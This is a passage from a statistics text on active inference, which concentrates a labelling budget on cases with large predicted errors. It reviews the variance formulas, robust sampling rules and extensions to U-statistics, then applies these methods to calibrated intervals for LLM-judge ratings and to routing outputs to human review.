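Random sampling spends the same effort on a flat as on a windmill, although the flat's residual is probably close to zero. Zrnic and Candès use the predicted error size to spend the budget differently, in a method they call active inference:

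1. Train the predictor f and the residual-scale model s on past labelled cases, as for prediction intervals.
2. Give each unlabelled case a labelling probability π(x) = b·s(x)/s̄. Here b is the share of cases that the budget covers, and s̄ is the average of s(x) over all the cases. Cap any probability above 1.
3. Decide at random, separately for each case, whether to collect its label, using that probability.
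4. Compute the estimate

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ f(xᵢ) + (ξᵢ/π(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ],

where n is the number of cases and ξᵢ is 1 if case i has a label and 0 if it doesn't.

Dividing by π(x) corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose each windmill has a one in four chance of being labelled, and a labelled one is worth 60 thousand more than its estimate. Its residual counts as 240 thousand, because it also represents three similar windmills that probably have no label. The factor ξ/π averages 1 over the random draws, so the correction is right on average for any f and any s, as long as every probability is above zero. When π(x) = b for every case, the method is essentially prediction-powered inference.

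As with prediction intervals, only the relative sizes of s(x) matter. No threshold split is needed, because the randomly sampled labels provide the calibration. The number of labels varies a little around the budget, with a standard deviation of about 30 for 10,000 cases and a 10% budget.

### The variance and the best rule

For a case with residual e = y − f(x), the random draw adds a variance of e²(1/π − 1) to its term in the sum. Zrnic and Candès combine this with the variation among the cases themselves:

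Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² · (1/π(X) − 1) ] ).

The first part, Var(Y)/n, would remain even if every case had a label, because the n cases are a sample from a larger population. It drops out if the target is the average of these n cases only, as it is for the city. The second part comes from labelling only some of the cases.

The sampling rule affects the variance only through E[e²/π]. Write σ(x) for the root mean square error among cases with features x, bias included. Raising the labelling probability slightly at x reduces this term at a rate of σ²(x)/π²(x). If that rate differs between two kinds of case, moving some of the budget to the kind with the higher rate reduces the variance. At the optimum the rates are equal, so π(x) is proportional to σ(x). The term then equals

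(E[σ(X)])²/b,

compared with E[σ²(X)]/b for uniform labelling.

The ratio of the two is 1/(1 + w²), where w is the standard deviation of the error sizes divided by their mean. At equal precision, the best rule therefore saves a fraction w²/(1 + w²) of the labels that uniform labelling needs. It saves only 4% when w is 0.2 and 20% when w is 0.5. Saving 60% requires w to be at least 1.2, so the population must have many easy cases and some very hard ones.

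The optimal rule uses the root mean square error, whereas s(x) usually predicts the mean absolute residual. The difference matters only if the shape of the error distribution varies between cases, and even then the loss is often small. Suppose half the cases have errors of fixed size and half have Laplace errors with the same mean absolute size. A rule based on s(x) labels both halves at the same rate. The optimal rule would label the Laplace half 1.41 times as often, but this would reduce the term by only 3%.

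### The two-group example with a 10% budget

The table compares four sampling rules on the two-group example, where the error standard deviations are 1 and 3. Each rule labels a tenth of the cases on average. The half-widths are for a 90% interval around the average of 10,000 such cases. In the last two columns, half of each sampling probability comes from the uniform rule.

| Rule | π, easy | π, hard | E[e²/π] | Half-width | E[e²/π], half uniform | Half-width, half uniform |
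|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.110 | 50 | 0.110 |
| Optimal | 0.05 | 0.15 | 40 | 0.097 | 43 | 0.101 |
| Reversed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 93 | 0.155 | 64 | 0.126 |
| Hard cases nearly ignored | 0.195 | 0.005 | 903 | 0.493 | 89 | 0.151 |

The optimal rule collects about 250 easy labels and 750 hard ones, and is as precise as uniform labelling would be with a 12.5% budget. This gain is modest compared with the precision a poor rule can lose. A rule that labels hard cases with probability 0.005 collects only about 25 hard labels, each with a weight of 200, and its interval is more than four times as wide as with uniform labelling.

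Zrnic and Candès limit such losses by mixing:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ)·π(x) + τ·b,

where τ is the uniform share. Every probability is then at least τb, so E[e²/π] can't exceed 1/τ times its value under uniform labelling. With τ = 0.5 the limit in this example is 100. The insurance is cheap if s is accurate, since it raises the optimal rule's term only from 40 to 43. But it doesn't make a bad rule good. The reversed rule is still worse than uniform labelling after mixing, and no value of τ below 1 would change that.

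### Coverage when the scale is wrong

In prediction intervals, a wrong s concentrates the misses on cases whose errors it understates. The interval for an average has only one target, and in large samples a wrong s affects only its width. The weights 1/π use the probabilities that the analyst actually set, so the estimate stays centred on the truth. The interval is

θ̂ ± z·σ̂/√n,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n terms in the sum and z is 1.645 for 90% coverage. This is the interval for the larger population. Because σ̂ comes from the observed terms, it grows when some residuals have very large weights. Zrnic and Candès prove that coverage approaches the target as the number of cases and the label budget grow together.

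The guarantee can fail badly when a few large errors affect the average and the sample is likely to miss them all. Suppose 10,000 cases have errors with a standard deviation of 1, except for ten cases that the predictor underestimates by 100. Those ten errors add 0.1 to the average. If s is wrongly very small for them and each has a labelling probability of 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of them gets a label. The estimate is then about 0.1 too low, with an interval of only ±0.05, and the labelled data show no sign of a problem. In most of the remaining samples, one of the ten gets a label and a weight of 100, so the estimate is far too high and the interval is very wide. Coverage is about 14% instead of 90%. Uniform labelling at 10% also falls short, with coverage of about 66%, because it misses all ten cases about a third of the time.

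In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure on real data. They estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled and a coverage target of 95%, three methods that used a model to guide labelling reached 65%, 82% and 63%. Uniform labelling reached 92%, with or without predictions. The initial model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these cases understate both the fraud rate and its standard error. All three guided methods already included a half-uniform mix, but at this budget the mix guarantees each transaction only about a 1.25% chance of a label, so a single fraud can still count up to 80 times.

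An analyst who can't rely on large samples can use intervals with a finite-sample guarantee. If outcomes and predictions have known bounds and mixing keeps π(x) above a minimum, every term in the sum also has known bounds. Zrnic and Candès therefore use a method for averages of bounded quantities. In their survey data, the resulting intervals covered the truth more often than required, but they were still narrower with active labelling than with uniform labelling.

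### Savings and losses on real data

The clearest success for a trained error model is on US census data, which Zrnic and Candès used to estimate how income in California varied with age, controlling for sex. They used half of the data to train one boosted-tree model to predict income and another to predict the first model's absolute error. On the other half, active labelling needed over 60% fewer labels than uniform labelling for intervals of the same width, and about 80% fewer than a method without predictions. Coverage was close to the 90% target for all three methods. The error model rarely predicted very small errors, so a uniform share of τ = 0.001 was enough.

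The target was a regression coefficient rather than an average, which probably contributed to the saving. Zrnic and Candès extend the method to any quantity that minimises an average convex loss, which includes medians and regression coefficients. For these targets, the sampling rule multiplies the predicted error by the case's influence on the target. For example, a wrong income for a very old person tilts the fitted line more than the same error for someone of average age. Uniform labelling ignores both error size and influence, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

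For yes-or-no outcomes, the classifier's own probability p replaced the error model, and each item's chance of being labelled was proportional to 2·min(p, 1 − p). This required around 25% fewer labels than uniform labelling in a survey on approval of US presidential candidates' messaging, and 20–25% fewer in a study of protein structure.

The savings depend on training the models on enough data. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey classifier on only ten responses, active labelling did worse than uniform labelling with the same classifier. Working through the cases one at a time and updating the classifier after every 100 new labels required about 40–45% fewer labels than active labelling without updates, and 30–35% fewer than uniform labelling. In the census task, where both models were initially trained on 100 examples, the reductions were 32–40% and 20–30%. Updating doesn't bias the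 estimate if the predictor and labelling probability for each case depend only on earlier labels.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether predicted errors help much when cases are labelled one at a time. They reran the public code on the survey data with different shares of uniform sampling, and purely uniform labelling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-uniform mix. The two were also similar on politeness ratings and wine reviews, where the sampling rule used a separate model of the absolute error. They also show that a rule which ignores the current case's features does best by settling on a constant labelling probability. A good s(x) uses those features, so it could still help, but the experiments are evidence that this benefit can be hard to obtain.

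For yes-or-no outcomes, part of the explanation may be the score 2·min(p, 1 − p). If the predictor returns p itself and p is correct, the root mean square error is √(p(1 − p)), which varies much less than the score. Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the cases and 0.5 for the other half. The scores are then 0.4 and 1, so the rule labels the second half 2.5 times as often as the first, while the optimal ratio is 1.25. As a result, E[e²/π] is 11% higher than with uniform labelling, even though every probability is correct. Mixing the rule equally with uniform labelling makes E[e²/π] almost the same as with uniform labelling alone. The optimal rule would reduce it by only about 1%.

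### Choosing how far to trust the scale

A fixed uniform share is too cautious when s is good and too trusting when s is bad. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the share from data. They define a path of sampling rules that all use the same budget, running from the original rule at ρ = 0 to the uniform rule at ρ = 1. The linear path is the mixture already described. The geometric path sets

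π_ρ(x) proportional to π(x)^(1−ρ),

which pulls the ratios between probabilities towards 1. If s exaggerates the two groups' error sizes as 1 and 9, then ρ = 0.5 takes the square roots and restores the correct ratio of 1 to 3. With only two groups, the linear path also passes through that rule, at a different ρ. The choice of path matters when there are more kinds of case. On survey data, the geometric path did better than the linear path and a third one based on square roots of the probabilities, so Li and colleagues recommend it as the default.

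Finding the best ρ requires an estimate ê²(x) of the squared error, which can come from past data or from a "burn-in" set of labels that counts towards the budget. The simplest choice is the ρ that minimises the average of ê²(x)/π_ρ(x). But if the original rule was already proportional to ê(x), this always selects ρ = 0, even when the error model is wrong, because the calculation uses no other evidence about the errors.

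Li and colleagues therefore allow for the possibility that ê² is wrong. For each ρ, they find the most damaging set of changes ε₁, …, εₙ to the squared errors, subject to a limit c on the overall size √(Σεᵢ²). They then choose the ρ whose worst case is least bad. With this limit, the worst case has a simple form:

(1/n) · ( Σ ê²(xᵢ)/π_ρ(xᵢ) + c·√(Σ 1/π_ρ(xᵢ)²) ).

The second term penalises small labelling probabilities. For a given budget, it is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so a larger c moves the rule towards uniform labelling. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation.

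With the reversed scale, ê² is 9 for easy cases and 1 for hard ones, so every estimated squared error is off by 8. If c allows for mistakes of exactly that size, the labelling probabilities are about 0.112 for easy cases and 0.088 for hard ones. This protection reduces E[e²/π] from 93 to 56, which is still slightly above the 50 from uniform labelling.

### What the guarantee requires

Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the variance is no greater than with either the original rule or uniform labelling. The theorem assumes that the chosen ρ converges to the value with the lowest true variance. They prove that it does so if ê² converges to the true squared error, only one ρ is best, and the labelling probabilities stay above a positive minimum. Each of the three paths has a single best ρ unless the original rule is already uniform.

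These conditions limit the guarantee's practical value. If ê² were accurate, labelling in proportion to ê(x) would already be optimal, and the worst-case step would have little to protect against. That step is meant for an inaccurate ê², which the theorem doesn't cover, as the reversed scale illustrates. The evidence for the full method is therefore mainly experimental.

The experiments measure effective sample size, the number of labels that uniform labelling would need for the same variance. On the approval survey, Li and colleagues used a small neural network as the predictor and varied the size of the burn-in set. With few burn-in labels, active labelling had a much higher variance than uniform labelling, but its variance gradually fell below that of uniform labelling as the set grew. The robust method was never worse than either. As expected, its rule was close to uniform when the error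 model had little data and moved towards the active rule as the model improved. The results on census data, with income and age as before, followed the same pattern.

They also tested three text-annotation tasks in which GPT-4o supplied both a label and a stated confidence. They estimated the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on whether a request seems polite, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. The active rule chose each text for human labelling with probability proportional to one minus the model's confidence. This is risky because language models are often overconfident. If the average confidence is 80% and the budget covers 10% of the texts, a text with 99% confidence has only a 0.5% chance of getting a human label. If GPT-4o is wrong about that text and it is labelled, the mistake counts 200 times. Active labelling often produced wide intervals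 for this reason. The robust method was essentially never worse than active or uniform labelling, and on some tasks it was much better than both.

In a simulated example, the true error size averaged about 1 in one region and 2 in another, but the error model predicted 0.5 and 2.5. With 1,400 labels, active labelling had an effective sample size of 1,213, and the robust method reached 1,491. Tailoring the limit on ε to the region where the model underestimated the errors raised this only to 1,495. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this limit, and that a poor choice can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

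### Other ways to set the probabilities

Another approach keeps s(x) as a ranking of the cases and learns how strongly the labelling probability should depend on it. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, fit a smooth curve from s(x) to the probability, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance within the budget. The curve can correct a score that exaggerates differences, as 2·min(p, 1 − p) did above. Because the curve is smooth, cases with similar scores get similar probabilities, which also prevents one faulty score from producing an extreme weight.

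Ma and Candès also adapt the rule to the quantity of interest. In one test, they used chest X-rays and a pre-trained classifier to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40. The younger group is smaller, and a few mistakes there can change the odds ratio a lot, so the rule should give its labels extra weight. With 10–20% of the images labelled, the method was about as precise as random labelling without predictions would be with nearly three times as many labels. It also did better than uniform and proportional labelling that used the same predictions.

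Deciding at random, separately for each case, whether to label it adds variance because the number of labels varies. This matters most when the residuals tend to have the same sign. In the extreme case, every residual is positive and each case's labelling probability is proportional to its residual. Every labelled case then adds the same amount to the correction, so the correction varies only because the number of labels does. Wu and colleagues remove this source of variance by drawing a fixed number of cases, one at a time, from those still unlabelled, and updating the predictor as labels arrive.

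They calculate the gain for a fixed predictor when only a small share of the data is labelled, in proportion to the true absolute residuals. The variance falls by 25% if positive residuals make up three-quarters of the total absolute error, but there is no gain if positive and negative residuals balance. On eight data sets, their method was more precise than separate draws in most settings, though simpler methods such as uniform labelling sometimes did better.

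The choice can also include which predictor to use. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) split a single budget between labels and several predictors of different cost. They label cases in proportion to the uncertainty left by the predictors they chose.

### Averages over pairs of cases

Some quantities are averages over pairs of cases, such as the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen people's incomes, which is one measure of income inequality. Statisticians call the estimate of such a quantity a U-statistic. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active labelling to U-statistics and shows that the size of the ordinary residual is no longer the right basis for choosing which cases to label.

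An error matters to the extent that it changes h(y), the average absolute difference between an income y and the income of a random other person. Raising y slightly moves it away from everyone who earns less and towards everyone who earns more, so the slope of h is the share of people who earn less minus the share who earn more. The slope is zero at the median, where a small error has almost no effect on the inequality measure, and 0.9 at the 95th percentile, where nearly the whole error counts. A rule based on s(x) would waste labels on middle incomes that are hard to predict but barely affect the result.

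Wang and colleagues therefore use a small set of labels to estimate two versions of h, one for true values and one for predictions. They train a model to predict the absolute difference between the two versions for each case, and label cases at rates proportional to the predicted difference. This model is a residual-scale model for h(y) instead of y.

Pairs make extreme weights more likely, because a pair contributes true labels only if both members have them. Two cases with labelling probabilities of 5% form a pair with a weight of 400. Wang and colleagues reduce the resulting variance by dividing the correction by the total weight of the labelled pairs instead of the number of all pairs. This introduces a bias that disappears in large samples. They also mix in the uniform rule with a 30% share.

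They tested the method on three data sets with 90% intervals, and coverage was close to the target on each:

- For income inequality in US census data, it needed about 60% fewer labels than random labelling without predictions.
- For surgical patients, the target was the probability that the changes in two patients' haemoglobin around the start of anaesthesia add up to a fall. The method needed about 20% fewer labels than random labelling without predictions, and 10% fewer than uniform labelling with them.
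- For news articles, the target was how well GPT-3.5's labels preserved the order from left to right in human labels. The savings were again about 20% and 10%.

The 10% savings measure the benefit of choosing which cases to label, since both methods in that comparison use predictions. The 60% saving for income also includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it isn't comparable with the saving of over 60% that Zrnic and Candès found relative to uniform labelling.

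## Uses in the evaluation of AI systems

Developers often want to know how people would rate a model's output, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper substitute is a judge, a language model that grades the output. Here the judge's responses are the features x, the human rating is the true value y, and a predictor f(x) estimates y from x. A residual-scale model can then estimate how far f(x) is likely to be from y.

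### A checklist score with a residual scale

In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) describe a pipeline for software teams that release a feature only if its outputs score well enough. They tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each quality, a language model answers a checklist of 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about the summary. Boosted trees then predict the average human rating from the answers.

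Four language models each answered every checklist five times, so each summary has 20 sets of answers and one human rating. Nguyen and Ghose used half of the summaries to train the predictor, a tenth to calibrate the intervals, and the rest for testing. The 90% intervals are residual-normalized, so this pipeline uses a residual-scale model, although Nguyen and Ghose don't describe how they trained it. Coverage on the test summaries was close to 90%.

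To check that the interval widths adapt, the study flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the checklist answers at random. The intervals widened as more answers were flipped, but this is weak evidence that the widths are right. Flipping answers doesn't change the summary's human rating, so the study could have measured coverage on the corrupted inputs too, but it reports coverage only for the originals. Random flips also produce contradictory answers, whereas a judge that misreads a summary may give a coherent set of wrong ones. The study doesn't compare these intervals with constant-width ones, so it doesn't measure what the scale added.

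### Intervals from a judge's own probabilities

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine conformal methods at a 90% coverage target. Each judge reasons about a text and then rates it from 1 to 5. Most of the methods use as features the log probabilities of the five possible ratings at the point where the judge gives its rating. The values to be predicted were human ratings of 1,600 SummEval summaries, 1,400 dialogue summaries and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. Three models served as judges, and the results are averages over 30 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

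The table shows six of the methods on SummEval with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The whole rating scale is 4 points wide.

| Method | What sets the width | Consistency: width, coverage | Coherence: width, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | Two estimated percentiles | 1.15, 94.2% | 2.87, 93.2% |
| Boosted CQR | Percentiles adjusted to shorten the intervals | 1.01, 87.8% | 2.73, 87.8% |
| CHR | A histogram of likely ratings | 0.67, 89.0% | 2.41, 83.0% |
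| R2CCP | A neural network's distribution of likely ratings | 0.69, 90.9% | 2.62, 89.6% |
| LVD | Errors on similar past cases | 1.01, 92.4% | 2.73, 89.8% |
| Boosted LCP | A local score adjusted to shorten the intervals | 0.76, 89.2% | 2.67, 87.3% |

None of the nine methods simply divides by a trained model of the residuals. Boosted LCP comes closest. Sheng and colleagues say it starts from a localized form of conformal prediction, but the software routine they list is probably the one for the boosted scaled intervals of Xie, Barber and Candès, which start from a trained scale. Sheng and colleagues prefer R2CCP for its balance of interval width and coverage.

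On the small reasoning sets, average coverage before any rounding was about 84–88% for R2CCP and 69–82% for CHR. A small calibration set, which Sheng and colleagues suggest as the cause, should make coverage more variable without lowering its average, because random splits make calibration and test cases exchangeable. Shortfalls this large suggest that the ranking argument did not hold, perhaps because an interval model was fitted and calibrated on the same cases.

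The study also gives direct evidence that a judge's errors are predictable. Sheng and colleagues regressed squared residuals on the five log-probabilities, in effect fitting a simple linear residual-scale model. Their test statistics imply that, for GPT-4o mini on SummEval, this regression explained 23% of the variance in squared residuals for consistency and 6% for relevance. The corresponding tests on the reasoning sets gave mixed results.

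Much of the error in an LLM judge's raw ratings is bias, and correcting that bias is better than widening the interval to cover it. GPT-4o mini's own fluency ratings had a mean squared error of 3.91. Using the midpoint of the R2CCP interval as the rating reduced the error to 0.44.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied eight of these methods and a constant-width baseline to judges that grade answers about images. For one judge and 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task, the average interval width was 3.23 with the constant-width baseline, 3.21 with LVD (which they describe as adjusting the width by a local standard deviation) and 3.05 with R2CCP. Coverage was about 90% for all three, so adapting the width with these features hardly shortened the average interval.

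A simpler adjustment worked better. Kumar and colleagues used interval widths from a pilot split to sort the tasks into easy, medium and hard, then calibrated each group separately. For easy tasks, the average width of the rounded R2CCP intervals fell from 3.55 to 2.96. For hard tasks, it rose from 3.63 to 3.78, and coverage from 96.7% to 98.2%.

Using several judges doesn't reliably help. Feeding the probabilities from all three of Kumar and colleagues' judges into one model gave wider intervals (3.14) than using the best judge alone (2.85). *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) instead averages the endpoints of several judges' intervals, giving more weight to judges with a better record, and recalibrates the result on a separate tenth of the data. The abstract reports more stable intervals, but on a set of 200 reasoning answers that tenth is only 20 cases, so the coverage any one user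 gets has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

### Predicting a score for each long output

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, predict scores that normally require a reference answer, such as how closely a program matches a known solution. Their benchmark covers 11 data sets, including summarization, translation, code and question answering. An 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote three outputs for each input, and the target scores were continuous, mostly between 0 and 1. They used up to 5,000 inputs per data set, with three-fifths for training, one-fifth for choosing the regression method and one-fifth for testing.

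Each predictor used one measure of confidence, either the model's stated confidence or how consistent the three outputs were. A random forest turned this number into an estimated score and a 95% interval. As an alternative, Hsu and colleagues showed a language model 4 to 16 scored examples and asked it for an estimate and an interval.

With the best consistency measure, the forest's root mean square error averaged 0.14, compared with about 0.22 for the prompted model. Intervals based on that measure contained 79% of the true scores, short of the intended 95%. Intervals based on the two versions of stated confidence contained only 6% and 16%, and the prompted model's own intervals contained about 44%.

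Hsu and colleagues used neither a residual-scale model nor a conformal step. They attribute much of the undercoverage to the random forest. This probably happens because agreement among the trees, as in any ensemble, doesn't measure the noise in individual scores. Calibrating on held-out cases would fix overall coverage, but disagreement among the trees might still be a poor guide to which scores are uncertain.

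They also found that the point estimates came close to their best accuracy with only 16 training examples. That is too few to calibrate a 95% conformal interval, which is infinite unless at least 19 labelled cases are set aside for calibration.

### Short scales and tied errors

On a five-point scale, a judge's rating can differ from a human's only by a whole number of points, from 0 to 4. One of Kumar and colleagues' judges matched the human rating exactly in 32% of cases and came within one point in 75%. A 90% interval of constant width around its rating must therefore extend at least two points each way, which covers the whole scale when the judge gives a 3.

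Dividing residuals by a predicted scale can fail when many of them are exactly zero. On an easier image-captioning benchmark, the same judge matched the human rating 81% of the time, so the median absolute residual was zero. A residual-scale model trained with absolute loss would learn that median, and scaling would then require dividing by zero.

Squared loss avoids the zeros but can give the wrong widths. Suppose easy and hard outputs are equally common, and a judge is off by one point on 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and correct on the rest. A perfect model of the mean absolute residual predicts 0.05 for easy outputs and 0.20 for hard ones, so a one-point error gives a scaled residual of 20 on an easy output and 5 on a hard one.

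At a 90% target, the multiplier is 5. The half-width is then 0.25 for easy outputs, so the interval contains only the predicted rating, and 1 for hard outputs. Coverage is 95% for easy outputs and 100% for hard ones, above the target because many scaled residuals are tied. At a 99% target, the multiplier rises to 20 and the half-width for hard outputs becomes 4 points, although no error exceeds one point. No single multiplier suits both groups here because their errors differ in frequency but not in size.

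Sheng and colleagues handle discrete ratings by moving each end of the interval to the nearest possible rating. This keeps every rating that was inside the interval and can add one just outside. In one case, coverage rose from 86.0% to 95.5% with no change in average width. Their summary ratings are averages of three people's scores, so they have 13 possible values. The adjustment is cruder with only five values. Kumar and colleagues' R2CCP intervals widened from 3.05 to 3.60, and coverage rose from 90% to 98%, well above the requested level.

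### Noisy human labels

A residual includes the human rater's error as well as the judge's. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 relative to the average score from a very large panel, and individual raters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If all errors are normal and independent, the half-width of a 90% interval is 1.84 for one rater's score, 1.26 for the average of three raters and 0.82 for the panel's average. Calibrating on single ratings therefore gives intervals more than twice as wide as needed to cover the judge's own errors. A residual-scale model trained on single ratings also can't separate outputs that the judge scores inaccurately from outputs that raters disagree about.

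Kumar and colleagues found intervals 4.5 times narrower on the captioning benchmark than on their main benchmark. The captioning benchmark averages several raters' scores, while the main benchmark has one rater per answer. Captioning is also an easier task for this judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better labels.

Sheng and colleagues built a human baseline by using one randomly chosen rater to predict the average of all three. The baseline's intervals on SummEval were about as wide as the judges'. This comparison favours the human, whose score is part of the average. If raters' errors are independent, a fourth rater, whose score is not in the average, would have twice the squared error on average, so matching the baseline is a better result for the judges than it appears.

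For answers that are either right or wrong, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) treats the human verdict as uncertain too. Its statistical model estimates the probability that each answer is correct, along with how often each judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. None of the interval studies above models its human labels this way.

### Repeated outputs

The 20 sets of checklist answers for one SummEval summary are not independent. Nguyen and Ghose keep them in the same split, which stops the predictor from being tested on ratings it has already seen but doesn't make the calibration set more informative. A calibration set containing a tenth of SummEval has 160 summaries, or 3,200 sets of answers. After the boosted trees combine the answers, predictions based on different language models differ by only about 0.16 points on average, so the 20 residuals for a summary are nearly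 the same. The standard deviation of coverage is therefore close to the 2.4 percentage points expected from 160 cases, not the 0.5 points expected from 3,200. Using one randomly chosen set of answers per summary, both in calibration and in use, would restore the exact ranking argument.

SummEval also contains several summaries of each article. Both SummEval studies split the data by summary, which can put summaries of the same article on both sides of the split. The measured coverage then applies to new summaries of articles already in the data, and may be higher than the coverage for new articles.

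In Hsu and colleagues' benchmark, the outputs for an input share one consistency score. A predictor that uses only this score gives all three outputs the same estimate and interval, so it can't identify the best one.

### A newly released model

Calibration data come from existing models, and a new model may make different mistakes or produce better outputs than any of them. The random splits in the SummEval studies don't test this, because they put outputs from the same summarization systems in both halves. Nguyen and Ghose left out one judge at a time when training the predictor, and agreement between judges stayed high, but they don't report interval coverage for that test.

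Sheng and colleagues tested intervals on a different kind of summary from the one used for calibration. When they calibrated on news summaries and applied the intervals to dialogue summaries, coverage for consistency was only 18–24% before rounding. With the datasets swapped, coverage for fluency was 27–54%.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, estimate a new model's Elo rating, which summarises how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. A judge compares the answers in place of people, and the residual is the gap between the judge-based rating and the human one. For the scale, they use a bootstrap standard error instead of a trained model. They compute it by resampling the model's comparisons and measuring how much its rating changes.

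This scale reflects sampling noise but not the judges' large bias, which led them to overrate strong models and underrate weak ones. Kargi and Salinas reduced this bias by replacing each win or loss with a win probability based on the judge's scores. The mean absolute error, averaged over eight judges, fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, and the median 90% interval narrowed by 39–70%, depending on the judge.

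Each judge made about 25,000 comparisons, but each model counts as only one calibration case. With 27 calibration models, the usual rank gives an expected coverage of 26/28, or 92.9%, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

Coverage fell to 71.2% when the same multiplier was used on a collection of comparisons with newer models, and to 82.4% on one in French. Recalculating the multiplier from models in the new collection raised coverage to 94.0% and 94.6%, but this requires human ratings for those models. In a test with models that appeared after a cutoff date, coverage was 93.0% with win probabilities and 77.8% with plain wins and losses. Removing a bias that depends on a model's strength thus made the intervals more reliable for later models, although the cutoffs were all in May 2025, so the result may not hold for every future release.

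### Sending cases to human review

Sheng and colleagues suggest treating a wide interval as a warning and relying on narrow ones to reduce manual review. A team with a pass mark can also check whether the interval lies above the mark, below it or across it. If the pass mark is 4, an output with an interval of 4.2 to 4.8 passes, one with an interval of 2.9 to 3.7 fails, and one with an interval of 3.6 to 4.4 goes to a person.

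Having people review only the answers with uninformative intervals may not reduce their work much. In Kumar and colleagues' main benchmark, 69% of the rounded intervals covered more than three-quarters of the scale. Since the endpoints are whole numbers, these intervals must run from 1 to 5, so people would still review more than two-thirds of the answers.

Overall coverage of 90% also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among the outputs that skip review. If 60% of outputs skip review and all the misses are among them, coverage in that group is 83%. If only 30% skip review, it could be as low as 67%.

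Selecting outputs with narrow intervals can make this worse, because it favours cases where s(x) is too small. Suppose errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every output, but noise makes s(x) 0.8 for half of them and 1.2 for the rest. After calibration, the narrow intervals have 84% coverage and the wide ones have 96%. A team that reviews only the outputs with wide intervals therefore accepts the ones with less reliable intervals unreviewed.

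Intervals may also miss some of the outputs that a quality check most needs to catch. For answers that people scored 1, the main judge in Kumar and colleagues' study gave scores that were too high by an average of 1.7 points, and the intervals contained the human score for 88.9% of these answers.

A team can get a coverage guarantee for the kept cases by fixing a cut-off for s(x) in advance and calibrating only on threshold cases below it. As with any bin of predicted error, on average at least 90% of the intervals for new cases below the cut-off then contain the human rating. This doesn't work directly for a rule based on the pass mark, because whether an interval crosses the mark depends on the multiplier. With such a rule, the team can estimate coverage by having people also rate a random sample of the kept outputs. For a sample of 200, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage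 points. Random checks can also reveal a drop in coverage after a new model arrives.
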